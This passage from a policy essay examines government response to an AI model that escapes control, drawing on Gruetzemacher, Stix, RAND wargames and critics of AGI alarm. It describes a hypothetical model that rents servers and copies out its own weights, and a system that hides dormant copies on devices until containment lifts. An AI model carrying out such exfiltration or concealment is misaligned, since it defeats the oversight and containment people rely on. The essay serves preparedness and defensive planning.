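In the example, the company can isolate the original model by itself. If both hosting firms agree to close the accounts, Class 0 measures might be enough to end the incident. If one of them refuses, or if the model has already moved elsewhere, officials would have to consider Class 1 measures, which could mean shutting down part of a cloud provider's network. Gruetzemacher points out that Class 1 measures work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. An American president has no power to send staff into a foreign data centre to switch it off, so he would have to persuade the firm or its government to act.

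Circuit breakers are easier to win support for, and Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. But they suit a different emergency from the one in the example, and triggering them may become more harmful over time. Pausing a stock exchange for a few minutes does little harm, but if hospitals come to rely on AI systems to assign beds and check prescriptions, an automatic shutdown could hurt patients even when the alarm is false.

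Stix and colleagues would start much earlier, with three things that people decide before they switch a system on:

- The deployment context is the use and setting people choose for the system, and whether a failure there could spread.
- Affordances are the tools and resources within the system's reach, such as a web browser or a payment account.
- Permissions are what the system may do with those tools without asking anyone.

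They concentrate on these because researchers do not yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. Applying their approach to the example means asking why a model under test could pay for servers and send its own weights out of the building. Blocking either action would probably have prevented the incident, at far less cost than closing a data centre. The three agencies take much the same approach in their October practices. They tell companies to give agents only the access a task requires, and to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in the setup.

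But access also makes an AI agent useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more of it, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced system has, or could get, enough resources to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They think it "highly unlikely" that society would then avoid such a threat forever, because even a system with the right aims can malfunction. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no numerical estimate, but it explains why a playbook devoted to prevention also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out.

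Somani and colleagues express less confidence in containment than either of the other papers does. They call firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and say containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend more research on containment, which is sensible but gives officials little to use this year.

### Options of last resort

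In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND studied what governments could do worldwide if ordinary containment of a rogue AI failed. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, the options were shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and using specialised AI systems against the rogue AI. Vermeer considered a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. He was unsure whether software designed to crowd a rogue AI out of its computing resources could compete with it.

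None of these is close to being a dependable plan. Gruetzemacher thinks that even a broad disruption of networks would probably leave a rogue AI able to keep spreading. He says an AI built to hunt another AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so governments might have to worry about both. He also expects widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

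He therefore asks for extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone uses them. Suppose a shutdown would kill a million people but would stop a rogue AI that would otherwise kill all eight billion. Without this condition, someone who only counted expected deaths would order the shutdown if there were more than a 1 in 8,000 chance that the threat was real. Nearly all the emergencies close to that threshold would be false alarms. But Gruetzemacher also admits that officials are unlikely to get high confidence quickly, so a government that followed his rule might act too late. Planners cannot remove this dilemma, but they can make it less likely to arise by dealing with incidents while smaller measures still work.

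### Working with the developer and other governments

Government officials cannot handle the incident in the example without the company, whose engineers know what the model can do, how much computing power it needs to run and which of its accounts it might have used. But the more candid the engineers are, the more legal trouble the company may face. As Hoefer points out, a good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which is just as useful to someone suing the company. The company's lawyers might well want to check every sentence, and the copies would keep running in the meantime.

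One solution is to reward early reporting. GovAI, a think tank, has recommended ways to encourage candid, early reports, including reports of near misses. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, the task force has urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability when they report critical incidents. If the article is right, the company in the example would have less reason to delay. But a careless company could then escape a penalty by confessing, so any protection should probably cover the act of reporting and leave the company responsible for the harm.

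Getting other governments to cooperate is harder. Gruetzemacher sets geopolitics aside, but he says that dealing with an AI that has entrenched itself around the world will require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. In the example, Washington needs each host government to preserve the evidence and then shut the servers down. To explain the urgency, it has to reveal that an advanced American model is on a computer in that country. A friendly government would presumably help, but a rival might prefer to keep a copy of the model, which would turn the incident into the largest theft of AI technology in history.

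Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, proposes that international institutions keep draft agreements ready for particular kinds of AI crisis, so that governments do not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty. It also recommends using existing channels to connect technical experts with policymakers. For the example, a useful draft would be a short promise by each government to freeze rented computers at another's request without copying their contents. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could carry such a request, but it does not oblige either government to comply.

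### Removing the threat and recovering

If both hosting firms closed the accounts, Gruetzemacher would count the model as contained but not yet neutralised. If a copy survived elsewhere, the crisis would start again once officials lifted the emergency measures. He describes a system that hides dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restarts once the authorities relax. Nobody has seen this happen, and it would require a very capable model. But the example has a much simpler version of the problem, because officials know about two rented computers and have no proof that there wasn't a third.

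The missing information is a complete record of what the model did. The agencies' advice to keep tamper-resistant logs may therefore be among the most valuable of their October practices. They also want companies to reconstruct the agents' actions, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. Without reliable logs, the surest remedy Gruetzemacher offers is to leave the containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

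Recovery from a small incident consists mostly of repairs and explanations. After a Class 1 or Class 2 response, the government would also have to restore whatever it had shut down. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for this by building reserves into the supply of food, medicine and electricity. He argues that leaders are more likely to approve a necessary shutdown if they know the country can survive it. These reserves would also help in a war or a severe storm, so they are good candidates for no-regret measures despite their cost.

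Gruetzemacher also wants governments to close off the routes by which a rogue AI could become unstoppable. For example, engineers could give power stations a physical off switch that only a person can operate. He builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who look for security measures based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. An AI that cannot get through the hardware has to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading a guard. Gruetzemacher also claims that such defences would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is much more speculative, since it assumes the AI would weigh its chances and hold back if they were poor.

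### What the exercises found

RAND has tested how people might respond to such crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Ten to 16 people play for two hours and need no preparation. They receive a briefing on the crisis and recommend a response, and in a second turn they learn how the crisis has developed.

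The scenario closest to the example is "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times with different players. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody can tell who is behind it. About a week later in game time, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they made it a high priority to identify the attacker quickly.

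Many players thought current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. Before a crisis, they wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a detailed response plan. They said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a plan. They also noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

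RAND ran a second scenario, "Societal Warfare", seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The adversary is China, not a rogue AI. It uses an information campaign to exploit Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports that players again had trouble with attribution, because protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also found that state and local officials might face the attacks first without clear communication from Washington, and that the United States and its allies lacked ways to respond together. A governor would probably want to know whom to call about an attack on a data centre, whether people or software were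 behind it.

Games like these are useful for showing what people need but lack. Four separate groups asking for a response plan and failing to find one is fair evidence of a gap. RAND chose the method because nobody yet knows which factors matter most in an AGI crisis, and watching experienced people argue is an easy way to find some of them.

These games cannot show how likely a crisis is. RAND's scenario began with the agents already spread around the world, so the players' pessimism about stopping them came partly from the script. If the game had started on the first day of the example, with two rented computers, the players might have been much more hopeful. The games also cannot test whether a measure would work, because no real network goes down when a player recommends cutting it off. And players with two hours and nothing at stake may be bolder, or more agreeable, than officials in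 a real crisis.

Canada tried a different kind of exercise in spring 2025, when the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, worked through several possible futures for AI and national security. Some of these futures involve a gradual loss of human decision-making, much like what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture". An exercise about a sudden crisis would miss a gradual loss like this, as would most response plans, because there is no clear moment to declare an emergency. But working through broad futures does not test whether officials know whom to call in a crisis.

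### What exists in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it mostly concerns terminology and would not help anyone shut down a server. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

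The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported for Semafor that the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned the president's science advisers to report on risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Counting from that meeting, the 120 days end in mid-February 2027, so the task force's advice to the president is not yet due. Stan notes that, according to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

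It is unclear how far the federal government can require companies to report incidents. After the visa applications came to light, the task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the agencies' October practices are voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, which suggests that the task force considers the question unsettled. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers should report, so the company in the example might have a clearer duty to report to California than to the federal government.

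The officials involved also disagree about how much oversight to demand. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had encouraged some oversight, while Michael represented those wary of new regulation. Because Michael is designing the reporting system, a legal duty to report, backed by penalties, is less likely. The system need not be weak, however, since someone who dislikes regulation can still want early warning of a breach.

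Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, thinks voluntary measures could be enough. He and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that can rival those of ordinary regulation. A company that hides a loss of control from its investors could face those consequences. This gives executives a general reason to be careful, but it does not tell them whom to contact when control is lost. Democrats in Congress have made a broader complaint, with Representative Lori Trahan saying that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing.

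The accord now has some deadlines, according to the White House's account of a 3 December meeting, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is supposed to have its own staff and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and the companies are to announce a process for checking that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the example fairly well. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. These steps could make an escape less likely and easier to notice, but they do not give anyone the power to contain a model that has already escaped.

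Some companies have gone further on their own. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Public reports let other developers learn from a failure. But if each company decides for itself what counts as serious, officials will struggle to compare warnings from different companies, an inconsistency that Somani and colleagues found in 2025.

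The Pentagon has the clearest legal duty to think about AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, reproduced by AGORA, gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. It is unclear whether he did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same act calls for a team to assess the department's AI models and a task force to build isolated computing environments for testing them. Both could help keep the military's own systems under control. In the example, however, the model belongs to a private company and runs on foreign civilian computers, so even a fully staffed Pentagon committee might not be the body that has to respond.

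## The charge of fearmongering

Some critics think governments should not write worst-case plans for AGI at all, because the danger is mostly invented. Lindsay, the bluntest of them, says the AGI he fears is "Arrogance, Grift, and Ignorance". He dismisses much of what people say about artificial general intelligence as bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without any interest in the truth.

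The charge combines several arguments about what machines can do, who profits from alarm, whether the story makes sense, and how frightened governments behave. Some of these arguments could be right even if others are wrong. For example, AI companies could profit from a fear that is justified, and a government could respond to a real danger by starting a pointless war.

### Machines that do not care

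Lindsay's estimate of "approximately zero" rests on a claim the philosopher John Haugeland made in 1979, that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland had an older kind of program in mind, but Lindsay thinks the point holds for modern language models because they cannot commit themselves to other people or to an institution.

Lindsay applies this to war. Armed forces describe decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can do much of the observing, automated weapons can do some of the acting, and AI can fill gaps in the data with statistical predictions. None of these supplies the judgement that guides the loop, including the goals and values that give the other steps their purpose. He considers judgement as much a human job now as it was in the Bronze Age. If AGI has to outperform people at everything,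 and machines cannot exercise judgement at all, then AGI will not arrive.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "everything". In early 2026 a commentary in the journal *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived, because language models have enough breadth and depth across fields to meet the standard people apply to one another. Salvaggio (2026) disputed this in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, writing that AGI is here only "if we squint". The commentary could be right about 2026 and Lindsay right about 2041, because they define AGI differently.

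Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech objects to the concept of AGI itself. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), a notice of an earlier version published by his own institute, the Internet Governance Project, lists three mistakes he finds in stories of AI doom: people assume that a machine can have general intelligence like a human's, credit machines with human goals and a wish to survive, and overrate the power that superior calculation brings. The last point is close to Fearon's view that a brilliant design does not make an army. The point about survival is a weaker objection to planning, because Mitre's argument about shutdown requires only that a system has a goal.

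AI has also improved a great deal since these critics wrote. In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that language models cannot reason, based partly on their performance on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. The best model then scored 43 per cent, while people averaged 84 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent, using a very large amount of computing power, and later models have done better still. The test's makers have since released harder versions, on which models did very badly at first and then improved.

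The scores refute that part of Kannegieter's case but do not affect Lindsay's, because solving a puzzle does not require caring about anything. It is hard to think of a score that would change his mind. This protects his claim from contrary evidence, but it also means the claim has little bearing on how much damage a system could do, which is what a planner needs to know. The model that sent real visa applications to the State Department presumably did not care about visas. As the Breakthrough Journal essay accepts, software can do terrible harm without being autonomous.

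If anything, Lindsay's view of judgement is a reason to plan. He lists overoptimism about automation and officers who depend on it too much among the real dangers of military AI. If he is right that machines lack judgement and that commanders will trust them anyway, somebody should work out in advance how to take back control when a machine gets an important decision wrong.

Most specialists share some of his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers in 2025, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But the scaling question covered only one route to AGI, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and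 still expect somebody to find another within ten years.

Putting the odds of AGI near zero also requires near-certainty about a hard philosophical question. An official might be 90 per cent sure that Lindsay is right about judgement, and put the chance of AGI by 2041 at 20 per cent if he is wrong. Her overall estimate would then be 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent, which is a little over one in a thousand per year. If AGI were sure to cause a disaster, that risk would just about justify the small planning office in the earlier example, assuming its plan could prevent a tenth of the damage, but it would not come close to justifying a crash programme.

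### Who gains from alarm

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as more likely, closer or more serious than the evidence supports. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, writing about the Iraq war in *International Security* in 2004, suggested several signs that distinguish it from ordinary caution. The claims go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible. Officials assume the worst on one question after another, even when the questions are largely unrelated, and they hold reassuring evidence to a higher standard than alarming evidence. Sometimes they argue in a circle, as when they infer that a dictator has weapons from his intentions, then cite the weapons as evidence of those intentions.

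Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the related idea of securitisation in the 1990s. A leader securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival, and succeeds if the audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. Lindsay uses the word more loosely, to mean exaggeration by people who stand to gain from it. His example is cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic warfare has overshadowed espionage, which is more common but less dramatic.

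Leaders can securitise a danger that is real. Governments treated nuclear weapons as a threat to survival, using secrecy and emergency powers, and they had good reason to. We can learn something about politics by showing that officials have begun to talk about AGI in this way, but we have to examine the technology to find out whether they are exaggerating.

Many people could gain from exaggeration. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and observes that promises of paradise and fears of apocalypse both help to sell AI. Safety regulation could help the leading companies by burdening smaller competitors. Defence contractors and the offices that buy from them benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race. Kannegieter mentions that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted AGI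 by 2027 and said the free world's survival was at stake, was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on that view.

*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complains more broadly that AGI is a goal so vague and absolute that it takes priority over every other. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. In OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, AGI reportedly meant AI that could make $100 billion in profits. An earlier example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI, and which failed to meet its own goals.

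This is a good reason to distrust warnings from people with something to sell, but a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. Weapons makers gain from fear of invasion, and invasions do sometimes happen. The motive does make the warning less informative. Suppose a company would warn of dangerous superintelligence with a probability of 90 per cent if the danger were real and 80 per cent if it were not. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to only about 11 per cent after hearing the warning. If the warning came instead from a person who would give it with a probability of 60 per cent if the danger were real and 10 per cent if it were not, the estimate should rise to 40 per cent. So the sensible response to a warning from an interested party is to ignore it and look for better evidence.

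Some of that evidence comes from people with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. More than 1,000 technologists and scholars called for a moratorium that year, Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune* in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*. Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. Commercial interest also poorly explains Yudkowsky's position, because the indefinite worldwide halt he wants would ruin the companies that supposedly benefit from his alarm.

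These people are not perfectly disinterested. A frightening prediction can bring a professor attention and research money, and Elon Musk signed the moratorium letter in the same year he founded his own AI company. Their opinions are also not independent, since many of them read the same papers and talk to each other, so a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements. Still, Hinton and Bengio would have had easier lives if they had kept quiet, and money does not convincingly explain why they spoke out.

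Lindsay could reply that "grifters amplify the AI prophets". On this account the prophets are sincere, but people with money decide which of them everybody hears. This is probably the best version of the argument from interests, and it is hard to answer. It means officials cannot judge the danger by the number of articles and conferences about it. But interests also work in the other direction, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has a strong reason to say its products are safe.

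A planner can also ask who a measure would benefit or burden. Expensive licences for AI developers might protect the biggest companies from competition, so their support for licensing deserves suspicion. A legal duty to report an escaped model within a day would mostly give those companies more work and legal trouble, so it would be odd to reject it on the grounds that AI companies profit from fear.

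### Whether the story contradicts itself

Lindsay's most unusual argument comes from logic. In standard logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction, a rule that logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose somebody believes both that it is raining and that it is not raining. He can then prove that the moon is made of cheese:

1. It is raining.
2. So either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, because the first half is true.
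3. But it is not raining.
4. So the moon must be made of cheese, because that is the only option left.

Lindsay calls this a fallacy, but each step is valid, and the fault is in the starting beliefs. He thinks AGI stories also start from contradictory beliefs, which would explain why their authors can draw any conclusion they like.

His evidence comes from a single book, *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), which was published after Kissinger's death. All the passages he quotes are from its chapter on security. "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, contains much of the same material, and the text reads differently in context.

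Lindsay first contrasts the statement that AI will be "a key determinant of order in the world" with the statement that it is a destabilising force. The two are compatible, because a determinant of order can affect that order for better or worse, just as interest rates are a key determinant of house prices even when prices are collapsing. The second statement also contains the condition "if unmanaged".

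He then contrasts a world in which leaders cannot trust "their most solid intelligence" with machines that can kill people "with little degree of uncertainty". In the essay, the first phrase comes from a passage about spying and deception, in which countries hide how far their AI has advanced. The second is about the accuracy of weapons. The two claims are compatible, because a general can have a missile that always hits its target and still have no idea what the enemy is planning.

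The last example is a sentence in which humanity will "either lose control" of a race among many competitors or suffer the rule of a single victor. These outcomes are explicitly presented as alternatives, so the sentence does not contradict itself, and it applies only if the future is a contest to build one dominant intelligence.

Lindsay could have found better examples. The essay first calls AI "immune to fear and favor", but later allows that an AI war may involve "ego, identity, and loyalty". It also describes how hard it will be for countries to know where they stand in the AI race, then predicts that war will depend mainly on assessing an enemy's intentions rather than its capabilities. These passages are at least untidy, though a generous reader could reconcile them, since the race and the battlefield are different and the essay mentions ego only as a possibility. Publishers Weekly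 complained in its review of *Genesis* that the book's predictions careen between the dystopian and the utopian.

The futures Lindsay points to are alternatives, so they hardly contradict one another. A fair objection is that a forecast with enough "mights" in it can never be wrong. An official who reads that AI could end war, make it endless, or replace nations with companies or religions has not learned what to do. Kissinger and colleagues do make a definite recommendation, though many people would disagree with it. According to The Washington Times (2024), they do not want anyone to build an AGI that surpasses the human intellect unless it is aligned with human values.

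The argument would have limited scope even if the book were hopelessly confused. Altman's expectation of abundance conflicts with Yudkowsky's expectation of extinction, but neither is contradicting himself. Contingency planners need to consider incompatible futures. A family can insure its house against both fire and flood without expecting both to happen at once.

### Red scares, dominoes and Iraq

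Kannegieter is more concerned with what leaders might do out of fear than with whether the fear is coherent. He writes that leaders who believe a contest for superintelligence is a matter of survival and will be over in a few years could "rationalize almost anything" to win. He compares this to the red scares, in which fear of communism destroyed many Americans' careers, and to the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow. That theory helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War and into supporting coups in Latin America. With AI, he worries that the government might panic and nationalise laboratories, restrict foreign researchers or ban some large models. Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project similarly warns that a climate of fear leads to overregulation and central control.

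The comparison holds even if the threat is real. The Soviet Union did have spies in the American government, and officials still ruined people who had done no more than attend a suspect meeting. The domino theory was also partly right, since Laos and Cambodia had communist governments by the end of 1975, though Thailand and Malaysia never did. Even someone who firmly believes in AGI should therefore take Kannegieter's warning seriously.

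The closest precedent for assuming the worst is the "one percent doctrine", described in the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response". Suskind says this rule came to guide the administration much more widely, including on Iraq.

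In the earlier formula, the doctrine replaces a *p* of 0.01 with a *p* of 1, so it makes the benefit of acting look a hundred times greater than it is. It also requires contradictory actions. In October 2002 the CIA told the Senate that Saddam Hussein seemed unwilling to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons for the time being, but would probably become less restrained if he thought an American invasion was inevitable. The chance that an invasion would provoke such an attack was surely more than 1 per cent, so Cheney's rule would treat it as a certainty too, and Washington would have to both invade and not invade. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that precautions create risks of their own, which people tend to overlook.

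The public case for war went further than the doctrine. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that most of the major judgements in the October 2002 intelligence estimate either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles, and concluded that Saddam had ended his nuclear programme in 1991. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and its aftermath. If Cheney had openly said that the chance was 1 per cent, Congress might have asked whether that justified a war. Kaufmann's article treats the episode as a textbook case of threat inflation.

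Iraq is a powerful argument against acting on the worst case, but a much weaker one against preparing for it. American commanders had kept a plan for war with Iraq since the 1990s, and for years nobody used it. United Nations inspectors returned to the country in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Inspection was a fairly cheap way to find out whether the worst case about Iraq's weapons was true, but Washington acted on that worst case and cut the inspections short by invading. The occupation supports the argument for preparation, because the administration had prepared only for the best case. *After Saddam* (2008), a RAND study by Nora Bensahel and colleagues, found that planners had expected a fairly benign aftermath and were not ready for the collapse of order that came.

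Preparation had its failures too. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists or a hostile state used the virus. Only about 40,000 civilians volunteered, and a few developed inflammation of the heart. But the government could stop the vaccinations when the threat did not appear, which is not true of an invasion.

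Large preparations can create pressure to act. By early 2003 the United States had sent a huge force to the Gulf, and keeping it there through the summer would have been expensive and hard on the troops. The build-up made waiting more difficult in a way that written plans had not. For AGI, the nearest equivalent would be a sabotage force ready to attack Chinese data centres, or a crash programme with thousands of employees. Smaller preparations, such as a list of telephone numbers and a rehearsed shutdown procedure, do not create this pressure.

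Kannegieter would probably accept much of this. He writes that a longer wait for AGI does not mean the world should stop caring, and that another decade would give policymakers time to prepare better and build trust between countries. He objects to the desperate things people do when they think they have three years left.

### Warnings that speed up the race

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long been sceptical of language models, but he also wants society to work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the people who warned most loudly about AGI wanted to slow it down but sped it up. By saying that language models were about to change the world, they gave the companies free publicity, and investors and officials believed them. The White House came to see the models as vital to the nation's survival. In Marcus's account, this is partly why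 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus fears that armed forces will now use unreliable systems in war and kill people by accident.

The essayist Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes, thinks the forecasters misunderstood politics. In Mock's view, they assumed officials would respond sensibly to a careful argument, and did not consider how an impulsive or ambitious official would react on hearing that a technology was "the hinge of history". The AI Now Institute calls this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. It adds that stories about existential risk encourage the idea of an arms race in which China must not get the dangerous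 technology.

The history of the industry gives this argument some support, since two of the leading competitors in the AGI race exist partly because their founders were worried about the technology. OpenAI's founding announcement in 2015 said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety later founded Anthropic.

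Marcus has more trouble showing how much difference the warnings made. ChatGPT had tens of millions of users within a few months of its release, which was enough to attract investors without any warnings of doom. A defence secretary could want software that reads intercepted messages faster than his analysts can without believing in AGI, and Marcus himself says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's behaviour. We cannot tell how much the warnings accelerated AI without knowing how fast it would have moved otherwise. Warnings may also have done some good. The White House accord of September 2026 followed years of alarm as well as a summer of incidents, though nobody can say how much either contributed.

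The effect of a warning about AGI probably depends on which danger it describes. Telling a government that AGI will give its owner decisive power makes AGI sound like a prize. Kissinger and colleagues' essay describes the likely reaction, in which an actor at the frontier who defaults to worst-case scenarios would "prioritize speed and secrecy over safety", for fear that there is no second place. A warning that nobody can control the system gives a government much less reason to want it first. Aschenbrenner's manuscript was firmly a warning of the first kind, and he concluded that America had to win. Chorev and Predd mix the two, asking in the same article for preparation and for steps to "turbocharge" American competitiveness.

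The effects of a warning matter for how officials should talk about their plans, but they don't show whether the danger is real, because a true warning can also have terrible effects. Officials can write and rehearse a response to an escaped model without telling the public that the end is near, and a quiet plan is less likely to start a race than a speech about survival. But they cannot keep everything quiet, because Congress has to approve new legal powers and funding, and a senator who wants votes for a shutdown law will be tempted to describe the most frightening case.

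Marcus also warns that if people predict AGI by 2027 and it does not come, the public may pay less attention when somebody has better evidence. He would consider that loss of attention serious because he thinks even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare. He adds that melodrama about the future distracts from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a similar complaint about defence policy. Mitre and Predd are fairly safe from the first problem because they never named a date. Advocates who tied their case to 2027 will find out in about a year whether the prediction has hurt their credibility.

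## The charge that AGI planning crowds out nearer needs

A government can be wrong to concentrate on AGI even if AGI is possible. Officials have limited time, money and expertise, so preparing for a machine that may arrive in ten years leaves them less for using existing AI well and making it safer. People can raise this objection without accusing anyone of grift or settling whether machines can exercise judgement.

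Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University made the best-known version of the argument in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. *Foreign Affairs* published the article in September 2025, two months after Chorev and Predd's. The two camps are closer than one might expect from the titles. Also in September, Horowitz, Mitre and Predd were among the editors of the volume on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues.

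### A marathon rather than a sprint

Horowitz and Kahn begin with the case that supporters make for racing to AGI. In this view, an AGI could improve itself in several ways at once and soon solve problems that have gone unsolved for centuries. The country that built it first would gain a huge economic and military lead and could stop others from catching up. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China took this argument seriously enough to call for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

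Horowitz and Kahn object that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race ends. They also doubt that AGI is close. In their view, the best language models of 2025 had many of the same weaknesses as those of 2022, including shallow reasoning, no long-term memory and a tendency to make things up. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's research to the Manhattan Project, but Horowitz and Kahn saw the model as a normal improvement.

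However good the models are, they have to spread before they make a country richer or stronger, and even transformative inventions usually take decades to spread. Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't have power outlets until many years later. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, yet the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production.

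If AI follows this pattern, the competition with China will last a generation, and the country that uses AI most widely will do best. Horowitz and Kahn think Beijing's policy is closer to promoting wide use than Washington's is. China's AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. China also invests in AGI, but Horowitz and Kahn judge that its emphasis is on AI that exists now or will soon.

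Other specialists read Chinese policy the same way. In testimony posted by Brookings (2026), a witness told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Chinese technologists who believe in AGI have a reason to keep quiet, because the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible source of rival power. Some of the silence may therefore be caution, which makes the public evidence harder to interpret. A plan for wide adoption can also fail, and many of China's AI data centres reportedly stand unused.

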